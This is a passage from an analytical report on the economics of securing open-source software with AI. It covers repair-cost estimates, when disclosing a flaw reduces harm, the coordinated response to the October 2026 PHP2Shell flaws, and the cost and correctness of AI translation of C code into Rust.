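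The checking cost an estimated $330 to $2,300 for each of the 55 fixes, compared with about $15,000 per patch for Glasswing's outside reviews. The low figure assumes that "two days" means two days of one person's time per project, so the six projects took 12 working days and cost $18,000 at the $1,500 a day assumed earlier for Glasswing's reviewers. The high figure assumes that all seven researchers worked both days on every project, which would have cost $126,000.

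Most of that gap comes from the share of reports that maintainers fixed after the checking. Checking a report in the pilot cost between $180 and $1,270, and the assumed price of a Glasswing review is not much higher than the top of that range. But maintainers in the pilot fixed 56% of the reports they received, even though they received more per project, about 16 compared with Glasswing's seven or eight.

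The proposed fixes probably helped. A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick said that just understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. But all six projects already had support from a GitHub security fund, so they may have had more time and better habits than the average project. Six projects are also too few to predict the results for 600.

### What the models cost to run

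DARPA, the American defense research agency, gave an early public measure of how cheap automated repair could become. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes as a $29.5 million contest, autonomous systems looked for flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source programs. In the August 2025 final, they found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task.

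This price covers running the systems but not developing them. The contest was also easier than ordinary repair in one important way, because the organizers knew where they had planted the flaws and could score the patches without persuading any maintainer to accept them.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported a much larger run on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. OpenAI's system validated 948 vulnerabilities and generated a patch for each, using $1.2 million in model use. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws in OpenAI Research*, puts this at roughly $1,280 per vulnerability. All 948 are privilege-escalation flaws, which let an attacker who already has limited access to a machine take full control of it. They are serious, but they don't give an outsider that initial access.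 The kernel's maintainers also still have to approve each generated patch.

| Program | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final | Running a system on one task | $152 |
| OpenAI's kernel run | Model use, per flaw with a generated patch | $1,280 |
| GitHub–Microsoft pilot | People's checking time, per fix (estimate) | $330–2,300 |
| Patch the Planet | Engineers' time, per merged fix (invented staffing) | $8,000 |
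| Glasswing's open-source scans | Outside review, per patch (estimate) | $15,000 |

No row covers the whole job, so the table can't rank the programs. But it suggests that the price of running a model is no longer the main obstacle. Even if models become ten times cheaper to run, the last three figures will hardly change, because they consist of people's time.

### What would it cost to patch everything?

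*Patching ~All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software?* (Niplav, 2025) estimates the cost of using AI to fix most vulnerabilities in open-source software, rather than only those in selected projects. The median estimate is about $1.9 billion and the mean is about $140 billion, with a 5% chance that the cost would be below $31 million and a 5% chance that it would exceed $168 billion.

An AI wrote the model in Squiggle, a language for calculating with uncertain quantities, and Niplav adjusted it. Niplav offered to justify the variables' values to readers who asked, but the post's argument uses only the totals. Readers can still work out what kind of inputs would produce such a range.

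A model of this type multiplies the amount of code by the cost of searching each line, and adds or multiplies in the work of repair. Suppose the amount of code that matters is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 between its 5th and 95th percentiles, the cost of searching a line by a factor of 100, and the remaining work by a factor of 10. If these errors are independent, the ranges combine like this:

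√((ln 1,000)² + (ln 100)² + (ln 10)²) ≈ 8.6, and e^8.6 ≈ 5,500

The top of Niplav's range, $168 billion, is about 5,400 times the bottom, $31 million. In this invented version, the amount of code accounts for almost two thirds of the variance on a logarithmic scale. Knowing that amount exactly would reduce the ratio to about 170, but knowing the remaining work exactly would only reduce it to about 4,000, so research on the remaining work would help little.

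Real prices suggest that both of the wider inputs matter. Niplav starts from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model that cost $0.15 per million input tokens, and notes that a model able to do this work would cost more. Mythos Preview cost $25, about 170 times as much. The amount of code matters too. OpenAI's run on the kernel, which has more than 30 million lines, cost $1.2 million. At that price, $31 million would pay for 26 programs as big as the kernel, $1.9 billion for about 1,600, and $168 billion for 140,000. Whether the right number is closer to 26 or to 140,000 depends mostly on how "security-relevant" is defined, which better measurement can't settle.

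A few very expensive scenarios pull the mean far above the median. If costs below the 95th percentile roughly follow a lognormal curve, they contribute only about $10 billion of the $140 billion mean, and the most expensive 5% of scenarios contribute the rest. A fund would not have to pay for those scenarios. As Niplav says, the work is easy to scale up or down and can begin with the most important software, so a funder can stop when searching the next program would cost more than it is worth.

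Niplav thinks the total is probably too low. It leaves out setting up the project, paying supervisors and reviewers, testing, and finding flaws that arise only when several programs interact. Some flaws lie partly in hardware, as with Spectre, a weakness in how processors predict which instructions to run next, and software fixes for these can badly slow machines. The work would also have to finish quickly, perhaps within a year, before attackers could use open-weight models of similar ability. Waiting for cheaper models would save money but use up the defenders' head start.

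Brundage instead proposed a fixed budget of $2.4 billion over three years. Of this, $1.4 billion would go to repairing open-source code: $100 million for the rest of 2025, $300 million for 2026 and $1 billion for 2027. The other $1 billion would pay for AI tools that help hospitals, power companies and similar bodies install patches and make other improvements. He also wanted AI companies to provide at least $1 billion a year in free or cheaper model use for five years, though this would cost them less than that because they sell tokens at a profit.

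The $1.4 billion is close to Niplav's median but isn't independent evidence for it. Brundage chose an amount that he thought would attract talent to the field, and didn't derive it from the number of flaws or the price of fixing them. The money for installation may be the stronger part of his plan, because IFP reports that hospital equipment takes 491 days on average to receive a critical security update.

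The return on full patching depends heavily on its cost, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose that exploited flaws in open-source software account for 3% of the $500 billion in annual cybercrime costs, that full patching would block 10% of this harm for three years, and that 60% of the benefit would have come anyway or is lost to attacks by other routes. Patching would then avert $1.8 billion in harm. At Niplav's median cost estimate, the project roughly breaks even. It returns $58 per dollar spent at the 5th percentile of cost and about one cent per dollar at the 95th.

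### Do funded projects have better security?

All of this assumes that money given to a project improves its security. In *O$$ Security*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Meyers, Brackett and Scott (2024) tested that assumption on the 1,000 most popular packages in each of two large collections, one for Python and one for JavaScript. They used a program called funder-finder to look for signs that a project received money from sources including GitHub Sponsors, Open Collective and Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers. They used another program, Scorecard, to rate each project's security practices from zero to ten, based on checks such as whether the project reviews code before merging it, uses fuzzing and fixes known vulnerabilities.

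Python projects with money from Tidelift, Open Collective or a GitHub sponsorship of the whole organization scored at least about one point higher. In JavaScript, only Open Collective and GitHub organization sponsorships were associated with a better overall score. Sponsorship of individual developers appeared to make no difference. Projects with several funders tended to score better, starting at two funders in Python and three in JavaScript. But funded JavaScript projects were less likely to use tools that keep their components up to date.

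The study compares projects at a single moment, so it cannot show that the money caused the better practices. A well-run project is more likely to have someone who applies for money, and sponsors may prefer projects that already look professional. Some of the link also arises because Tidelift requires the projects it pays to publish a security policy, and Scorecard awards points for having one.

Tidelift's own data provide slightly better evidence about cause. The company followed 26 projects for twenty months while paying their maintainers to improve parts of their Scorecard results. Their scores rose steadily, while those of a comparison group stayed flat or fell. Maintainers will therefore probably do specific tasks if someone pays for them. But the sample was small, Tidelift described the comparison group poorly, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer break-ins.

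Meyers and colleagues recorded whether a project had a source of money but not how much it received, so their results can't give a benefit per dollar, even if funding caused the entire difference they found. They suggest a randomized trial as the best way to learn more but warn that it would be expensive and awkward to run. A fund with more good applicants than it can support could run one fairly cheaply by choosing among them at random and comparing how fast the funded and unfunded projects patch serious flaws.

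### Would attackers have found the same flaws?

Even if money does produce patches, they may not be worth having, according to *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) by the security engineer Eric Rescorla. Fixing a flaw that attackers would never have found prevents no harm, while the published patch exposes everyone who is slow to install it. Rescorla also found no clear evidence that years of finding and fixing flaws had made software noticeably better. This is the result one would expect if software contains a very large number of flaws.

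His argument can be written as a simple test. Let p be the probability that attackers would find the flaw on their own, A the harm if they find it first, B the harm to slow installers after a patch appears, and C the cost of finding and fixing the flaw. The repair pays only if

p × A > B + C

Suppose A is $10 million, B is $1 million and C is $10,000. Then p has to be just over 10%, and a program that cut the cost of the repair to zero would barely change that figure.

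Two studies from 2017 estimated how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered, and their results fall on either side of this threshold. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection and found that outsiders had publicly discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws after a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and phones, and estimated that 15% to 20% are rediscovered within a year.

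The studies looked at different kinds of flaws. Exploit collectors prefer flaws that others are unlikely to notice, while public bug records cover programs that many researchers search at once. The chance of rediscovery also adds up over time. At 5.7% a year, it reaches about 25% within five years, so even the lower rate would pass the test for software that stays in use long enough.

The value of repair money depends on what share of the flaws defenders find are also held by attackers, and neither rate quite measures that. Suppose attackers hold 50 flaws in a program, defenders find 500, and ten are on both lists. The share that matters to a funder is then 2%, or ten of 500. RAND's figure resembles the 20% of attackers' flaws that defenders found, because it measures how much of a private collection the public discovers.

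AI search has probably made it more common for different people to find the same flaw, at least among defenders. In May, Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same tools kept reporting the same flaws (Poireault). *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a third of the 948 kernel flaws were being publicly discussed. OpenAI's October *Patch the Planet* update says that the security company Wiz independently found the same PHP flaws as the initiative's own researchers.

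If attackers use similar models, p rises and repair becomes more urgent, but other defenders also become more likely to fix the flaw first. Suppose the chance that an attacker would find a flaw rises from 10% to 50%, while the chance that another defender would fix it first rises from 10% to 80%. Assuming the two are independent, the chance that a funder's repair makes the difference rises only from 9% (10% × 90%) to 10% (50% × 20%). A large rise in rediscovery can therefore leave the value of the money almost unchanged. The money is more useful for projects that other defenders neglect, and these are rarely well known.

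AI also raises B, because it helps attackers turn a published patch into an exploit faster. Installing patches faster lowers B. If B in the earlier example fell from $1 million to $200,000, finding the flaw would be worthwhile whenever p was above about 2%.

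## Getting a fix onto millions of servers: the PHP flaws of October 2026

How quickly a fix is installed matters most for software that runs on millions of separately managed machines, such as PHP. This open-source programming language for websites is used by about 70% of the sites whose server-side language is known, including Wikipedia and every site built with WordPress. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released an emergency update for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, someone without an account could use them to run commands on a web server.

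### A fault that seemed harmless

In 2024 Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for PHP's first outside security audit in years. The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, describes what followed in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). While fixing one of the audit's findings, a developer under contract to the Foundation noticed the first signs of a deeper fault. The security team suspected that attackers might exploit it, but nobody found a way, and other flaws looked more urgent.

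The team drew up several fixes, but these risked breaking older programs, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus, feared making the wrong choice, and had few people who knew that part of the code well. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls a "structural failure".

Waiting was defensible given what the team knew in 2024. The chance that attackers would find the flaw on their own (Rescorla's p) seemed low, while a clumsy fix would certainly have harmed some websites.

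That estimate changed in the summer of 2026. On 30 July the security company Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026), its researchers expected little because many others had already searched PHP with AI. The PHP Foundation had scanned the code with Anthropic's Mythos earlier that year. But Stefan Esser, one of Calif's researchers, had found a related weakness in 2004. The team asked questions based on his work and had a critical result within days.

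Calif reported on 11 August that outsiders could take over servers through the fault noticed in 2024. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and Wiz reported more ways to attack it on 24 August. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) quotes Wiz's researchers, who thought the attack was close to the limit of what people could work out without AI. So AI's main contribution was to prove that a fault the maintainers already knew about was dangerous.

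### Ten weeks of secret preparation

From 11 August the Foundation's whole security staff gave the fix priority, eventually working through weekends and around the clock. PHP's maintainers led the repair. OpenAI coordinated the wider effort, in which Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared protections that would work before site owners updated. The plan was to get fixes to the largest hosting companies before the public release (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*).

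*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the participants kept the flaws secret because AI models can quickly produce exploits for newly discovered flaws. They wanted patches to be available at the moment of disclosure. But preparing on this scale means telling many organizations, and each one might leak. If each organization has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is 10% after telling 20 of them and 63% after telling 200. The first 20 should therefore be the hosts with the most servers, since the next 180 add much more risk and probably less protection. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for future cases, which lets the maintainers decide who learns first.

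On 20 October, the PHP flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. According to The Hacker News, the team had planned to release the update on 22 October and brought it forward by a day. It gave the public short notice that the update would come at 14:00 UTC on the 21st. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) quotes the team's warning that it might release even earlier if details leaked or attacks began.

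The repair and coordination probably cost no more than a few million dollars. If 20 people worked full time for the ten weeks, at an illustrative $6,000 a week each, the total would be $1.2 million.

### Release day

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites, switched on rules to block the attack at 03:02 UTC, eleven hours before the patch. Such rules protect sites even if their owners take no action, and they cost the owners almost nothing. However, they stop only requests that resemble known attacks, and the PHP team warned that only updating fully protects a server.

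Many owners chose to take their sites offline. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) lists the Internet Archive and government agencies in the Netherlands and Finland among them. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) counts dozens of sites in the United States, Britain and elsewhere. Some Japanese banks also closed their websites. The FBI, the National Security Agency and Japan's prime minister told organizations to update.

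An owner who closes a site accepts a certain loss to avoid a possible break-in. An online shop that earns $10,000 a day loses at most $2,500 by closing for six hours. If a break-in would cost it $100,000, closing makes sense only when the chance of a break-in during those hours is above 2.5%. Attack data from the following week suggest that the risk to an ordinary site was much lower, but owners couldn't have known that on the morning of the 21st.

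Installing the patch probably cost far more than writing it. Forlini cites an estimate by the security company Palo Alto Networks of 22.6 million potentially vulnerable installations. If nine in ten updated automatically at no cost and each of the others took an hour of someone's time at $60, installation would cost about $136 million, over a hundred times the guess for the repair. A funder who looked only at the maintainers' budget would therefore miss almost all of the cost of the fix. The share of automatic updates, the hour and the $60 are invented too, but installation would still cost far more than the repair even if they changed a lot.

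### Did the preparation prevent mass hacking?

Attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch was released, as Arghire reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). Whittaker notes that Amazon also saw some exploitation before disclosure, and infers that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

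Far more attempts followed the release. Cloudflare had counted millions by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (2026). CrowdSec, a company that pools attack data from its users, saw attempts from 1,187 internet addresses in the first five days. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) describes the number of new addresses as flat at about 130 a day. It would probably have climbed if criminals had found a method that worked everywhere.

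The number of real victims is much less certain. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful attack as of 26 October, apart from attacks on decoy servers. One startup owner had said that hackers stole his company's source code through PHP. Palo Alto Networks linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, then withdrew the claim. On 26 October the American cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws, but *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the extent of successful attacks remained unclear.

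Whittaker concluded on 30 October that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. He credits the private preparation, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Decoy servers, which security companies leave open to attack to record what happens, help to separate these explanations because some of them were unpatched. GreyNoise had logged 209,276 attempts on its decoys by 28 October, according to *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026). The first success against a vulnerable decoy came only that morning, a week after the release. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successes by the 26th, but he had deliberately configured his servers in a way that made the attack easier.

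Most unpatched decoys therefore seem to have survived the first week as well. The difficulty of the attack probably protected more sites that week than the preparation did. The preparation becomes more valuable as attackers improve their exploits, which they have room to do. Sanabria, a security analyst, wrote on 26 October that the publicly available exploits did not work, but the head of Trail of Bits says his company has an unreleased one that works reliably on standard servers.

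Many servers will still be vulnerable if attackers build a similar exploit. At the end of October, Whittaker put the number of unpatched websites and servers in the millions. Alspach quotes a security consultant who expects small and medium-sized businesses to suffer most because they lack the staff to patch at once. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists PHP versions 8.1 and older as receiving no official fix, so anyone running them has to move to a newer version or find a supplier that has patched the old one.

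Counting victims cannot measure the harm averted, which depends on what would have happened otherwise. The value of the preparation is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if Calif had published its findings in August with no patch ready. For the value of the search, the comparison is with what would have happened if Calif had never looked. In that case the flaws might have stayed hidden for another decade, or criminals might have found them in 2027 and attacked servers for months before anyone noticed.

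The evidence about the second history is mixed. Three teams reported the same underlying fault within two weeks, which suggests that attackers with similar models would soon have found it too. But the teams were looking at the same program with some of the best models available, and earlier AI searches had apparently missed the danger. The attempts of 17 October don't settle the question either, because it isn't clear how the attackers learned of the flaws. They may have found them on their own, in which case the patch came just in time, or a leak from the disclosure process may have made the attempts possible.

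Even so, the preparation would not have had to prevent many break-ins to repay its cost. If an average break-in costs a site $2,000, preventing 600 of them, or about one for every 38,000 potentially vulnerable installations, would cover the guessed $1.2 million. Adding the $136 million for installation raises the number to 68,000 break-ins, or 0.3% of installations, though owners would have had to pay that $136 million no matter when a patch appeared.

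### When finding a flaw raises harm

The harm to slow installers and the harm from a secret attack both depend on timing, but they are fixed amounts in Rescorla's test. The harm to slow installers grows as AI shortens the time attackers need to turn a patch into an exploit.

One can measure them in machine-months of exposure, where one machine-month is one unpatched machine for one month during which attackers have a working exploit. Suppose someone reports a flaw and the maintainers publish a patch. Owners take r months on average to install it, and the unpatched share shrinks at a steady rate, so a fraction e^(−t/r) of machines is still unpatched after t months. Attackers have a probability q of turning the patch into an exploit, which takes them d months. Adding up the unpatched share from month d onwards gives the exposure per machine:

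exposure if someone reports the flaw = q × r × e^(−d/r)

Now suppose nobody reports it. Attackers find it themselves with probability p and use it secretly for z months, until defenders notice and the maintainers publish a patch. Owners install this patch just as slowly, but the attackers' exploit is ready from the start:

exposure if nobody reports the flaw = p × (z + r)

Leaving aside the cost of the search, reporting the flaw raises harm when the first amount is larger than the second, which means when

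p < q × r × e^(−d/r) / (z + r)

For example, suppose a program runs on a million machines whose owners take three months on average to patch. Attackers have an 80% chance of building an exploit from the patch, which takes them a month, and they could use an unreported flaw secretly for two months. Reporting the flaw leads to 1.72 million machine-months of exposure, while keeping quiet leads to 5 million times p. If p is 20%, keeping quiet leads to 1 million, so reporting adds 720,000 machine-months. If p is 60%, keeping quiet leads to 3 million, so reporting prevents 1.28 million. The two choices lead to equal exposure when p is 34%.

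| Situation | Reporting raises harm if p is below |
|---|---|
| The example above | 34% |
| AI gives attackers an exploit in three days, with 95% probability | 55% |
| The same, but a flood of patches doubles installation time to six months | 70% |
| AI-assisted attackers, but owners install within two weeks on average | 16% |
| AI-assisted attackers and three-month installation, but half the machines are protected before publication | 28% |

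AI raises the threshold from 34% to 55%, but it also raises p. If p rises from 20% to 60%, reporting goes from clearly harmful to slightly helpful. The third row matters most for programs that look for flaws in bulk. Each new patch takes time from the same administrators, so finding one more flaw can delay the patching of all the others. A search can therefore increase total harm even if each flaw was worth reporting on its own.

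Machines that never receive the patch make disclosure riskier still. If one in ten stays unpatched for the two years after attackers can begin, the threshold rises from 55% to 69%. This is a serious concern for PHP, which has many old installations. But the threshold is lower because the largest hosts had their fixes early and the attack was hard to reproduce. Three reports of the same fault within two weeks also suggest a high p, so disclosure probably reduced harm in this case, though none of these quantities is known well enough to say by how much.

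The PHP team faced the same trade-off again two days after the October patches, when a third flaw became public. *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Foundation judged that the flaw required "a very unlikely combination" of settings and left the fix for a routine release. That spared millions of administrators a second emergency update but left a publicly known flaw unpatched for about four weeks.

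### What OpenSSF and the EFF want funded

In *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) argues that funders should pay for audits and also for the expertise, testing, decisions and maintenance needed to resolve findings safely. It also argues that investment in the code and responsibility for installing updates "must advance together". Vendors have to build each fix into their products and make updating easy, and governments have a role as both funders and users of the software.

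The history of the fault supports the first recommendation well. An audit had exposed the warning signs in 2024, but the team had too few people and no way to choose a fix. In 2026 the Foundation could put several people on the problem full time, which it says would have been impossible without its funding. The many unpatched servers support the second recommendation, since more money for PHP's maintainers would not have updated them.

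The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sees the episode as evidence that corporations should give open-source projects both money and people. Its article *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) stresses that critical software depends on a few volunteers working in their free time. That is only partly true of PHP. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small team of volunteers and developers paid by the PHP Foundation. The team's workload does support the EFF's case. From July to mid-October, it published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce.

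But money alone would not have prevented the delay. The developer who noticed the fault in 2024 was already working under a paid contract, and the delay was partly due to the team's need for consensus. The team has since begun to allow majority decisions, which costs very little.

Later events strengthen the case for steady funding over a single grant. On 19 November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Within days, another flaw had reopened the same route of attack (Arghire, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, 2026).

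Funding the repair in 2024 would probably have been a bargain. Two engineers for a year, at an assumed $200,000 each, would have cost a third of the guessed cost of the ten-week emergency. Server owners could have installed the fix in a routine update, and attackers reading the patch would have had much weaker AI models to help them exploit the flaws.

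## Rewriting code in a memory-safe language: the Great Refactor proposal and Android's record

Rewriting code in a memory-safe language removes a whole class of flaws at once, including those nobody has found, whereas a repair fund pays to remove flaws one at a time.

### How a language can prevent a class of flaws

A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. Wallach's *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* gives a small example in C. A program sets aside eight bytes for a password, close to a flag that records whether the password was correct. It then copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. A long input overwrites the flag, and the program lets in someone who never knew the password. In another common flaw, a program keeps using memory after releasing it, by which time an attacker may have filled it with other data.

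C leaves it to programmers to avoid these mistakes. In Rust, each piece of memory has one owner, and the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) tracks which other parts of the program may use that memory and for how long. The compiler rejects code that might use memory after its release. Rust arrays also carry their length, so a program stops if it tries to read or write past the end of one. A mistake that could have let an attacker in therefore causes a compiler error or a crash. Programmers can lift some of these restrictions inside blocks marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware.

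Wallach, a program manager at DARPA, says roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows involve memory safety. Rust, a memory-safe language, does not prevent faulty logic or attacks that exploit processor timing. Rust programs can also have expensive crashes. Wallach traces a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 to Rust code that stopped on a missing value.

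### How the Great Refactor arrives at $2 billion

The Institute for Progress published *The Great Refactor* in August 2025. In it, Bradley and Sastry propose a nonprofit that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code, mostly C and C++, into Rust before 2030. The project would cost about $100 million over five years, and they expect it to save about $2 billion.

About $70 million of the budget would pay 43 staff, including 15 Rust engineers to check the translations. Another $10 million would go to grants for maintainers, and only $5 million to running AI models.

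Bradley and Sastry give four inputs for the savings. An exploited incident costs $4.8 million on average, fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, and 70% of vulnerabilities come from memory safety. They don't state how many vulnerabilities the 100 million lines contain. If that number is N, the most natural way to combine the inputs is

savings = 0.7 × N × (0.005 × $4.8 million + $3,000)

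Each memory-safety flaw is then expected to cost $24,000 in incidents and $3,000 in repairs. Savings of $2 billion imply about 106,000 flaws in total (N), or roughly one per thousand lines. About 74,000 of these would be memory-safety flaws, or 740 per million lines.

Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports a slightly higher figure, close to 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++ in Android. At that density, the same calculation gives savings of $2.7 billion.

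However, most of these flaws would remain undiscovered for a long time. According to The Hacker News (2025), Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019. If Android contains 5 million lines of C and C++, as many as it now has of Rust, a density of 1,000 flaws per million lines would mean 5,000 flaws. Finding them at the 2019 rate would take 22 years. Vander Stoep doesn't explain the counting method, so Google may also be including flaws that it caught before release.

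OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel also suggests a lower number. It validated 948 flaws in more than 30 million lines, or about 32 per million, though it counted only one kind of flaw. Undiscovered flaws cost nothing, so 74,000 is probably much too high for the next decade.

### What a translated line costs

If the savings estimate is right, translation saves money at any cost below $20 a line. The plan's budget comes to $1 a line. Wallach quotes an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. At that price, the Great Refactor would cost $100 billion, fifty times its projected savings.

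The industry estimate of $1,000 a line is for work done by hand, and it seems too high for most software. A Rust engineer in the Great Refactor budget costs $280,000 a year with benefits, so at that rate the engineer would finish only 280 lines a year. Anthropic (2026), in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*, says migrating a million lines used to cost $3–4 million, or $3–4 a line. The same engineer would have to migrate 70,000 to 93,000 lines a year to match that, which seems too fast. Bradley and Sastry write that even a moderately sized C program would take several person-years. If that means three person-years for 50,000 lines, the cost is about $17 a line, just under the break-even point.

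AI has made the translation itself far cheaper. The largest example is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Bun was written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, as they do in C. One of its founders, now at Anthropic, used the company's models to rewrite it in Rust. The rewrite took less than two weeks and cost about $165,000 at list prices. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the original at 535,496 lines, or about 31 cents a line. Anthropic shipped the Rust version in one of its products in June.

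Much recent work on translating C comes from DARPA's TRACTOR program ("Translating All C to Rust"). Six teams started in June 2025. One of them, at Intel, translated libgit2, a library for managing versions of files, and its command-line tool. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) report an average cost of 55 cents for each of about 4,600 functions and other pieces of code. The total is around $2,500 for 112,000 lines, or about 2 cents a line.

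In work outside TRACTOR, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues translated six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language (*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, 2026). The interpreters had 6,000 to 23,000 lines each. Each translation cost $460 to $1,780 and needed at most 11 short human interventions.

| Estimate or project | What the price covers | Cost per original line |
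|---|---|---|
| Industry estimate quoted by Wallach | Rewriting | $1,000 |
| Anthropic's figure for earlier migrations | Engineering | $3–4 |
| Great Refactor | Whole budget | $1 |
| Bun | Model use | 31 cents |
| Six interpreters | Model use | 2–30 cents |
| libgit2 | Model use | 2 cents |

The Great Refactor's $5 million for AI comes to 5 cents a line. That would be enough at the libgit2 price, but at Bun's price the models would cost $31 million. The higher price would add only 26 cents a line.

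The size of program AI can handle has also grown quickly. A daily.dev summary of a January 2026 magazine article describes AI tools as reliable for programs of up to 5,000 lines with human oversight. It also lists finding the $100 million among the challenges the Great Refactor still faces.

### Is the translation correct?

The cheap libgit2 translation compiled and contained no unsafe code, but it did not work properly. Its help command ran, but other commands crashed immediately. The Intel team had deliberately left out the library's tests, so the model got feedback only from the compiler, which accepts a function that does nothing. Some file operations were empty placeholders. With eight hours of human guidance, an AI assistant then got the standard benchmark running and made one command match the original exactly. The repair was cheap, but it left the rest of the library unproven.

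Tests help a lot with translation. The Intel team also translated 80 small C projects (150 to 3,000 lines each) that TRACTOR's evaluators had chosen for their difficulty. With feedback from expert-written tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 75 translations that passed every test.

But passing the available tests is weak evidence that two programs behave the same. Wang and colleagues' six interpreters passed all the tests the system had worked with, but only 62% to 92% of new ones. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026), who run the TRACTOR program's evaluation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, stress in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* that their measure of correctness is only as reliable as its tests. They also found that one team's tool had produced a safe function that the translated program never called, because an unsafe wrapper performed the whole task.

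*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) is the most thorough check so far. It covers eleven translation systems whose makers had published both the C code and the Rust. Hassnain ran both versions on the same inputs and counted a difference only where the C standard defines what the program should do. All eleven systems had released faulty translations, with 160 defects in total, including 93 plain errors on ordinary inputs. For example, one translated command prints the last three lines of a file when it should print the last three bytes.

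The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of those cases, the check had never compared the original and translated programs on an input that would reveal the problem. Hassnain probably missed some defects too, because his tests caught between 20% and 91% of the bugs he planted to evaluate them. Several of the systems date from 2024 and used older models, so newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but a newer model wouldn't fix a check that never runs the right input.

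Most of these defects would not let an attacker in, but they matter for adoption. Wallach points out that a team will abandon its old C code only if it has evidence that the new code does the same job, and old programs often lack good tests. Bun had the unusual advantage of a large test suite that did not depend on the old language, but 19 faults still surfaced after the switch. All have since been fixed.

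The Great Refactor's 15 Rust engineers could not read all the code, because each would have to check about 740 lines an hour for five years, or one every five seconds. If they read 200 lines an hour, checking would cost 78 cents a line at the plan's salaries. Adding 31 cents for the models and 72 cents for the rest of the budget brings the total to $1.81 a line. At a very careful 20 lines an hour, the total would be about $8.80. Both totals are below $20, so the plan could go far over budget and still pay for itself, provided that the $2 billion figure is right.

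Automated checking may also reduce the need for human readers. The Intel team had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 small C libraries. The tests exercised 88% of the code's branches on average, for about $13 per library. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, from another TRACTOR team, describes a tool under development that would go further by formally verifying that the C and Rust versions behave alike.

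A compromise is to leave the C in place and wrap it in a safe Rust interface, so that new Rust programs can use it without unsafe code. The old C code still runs underneath, with whatever flaws it contains. In *Crustify*, Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues (2026) wrapped 42% of libgit2's public interface for $2,308. That is nearly as much as the Intel team paid to translate the library, probably because the wrappers went through much more testing and review.

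### How often attackers exploit a flaw, and what it costs

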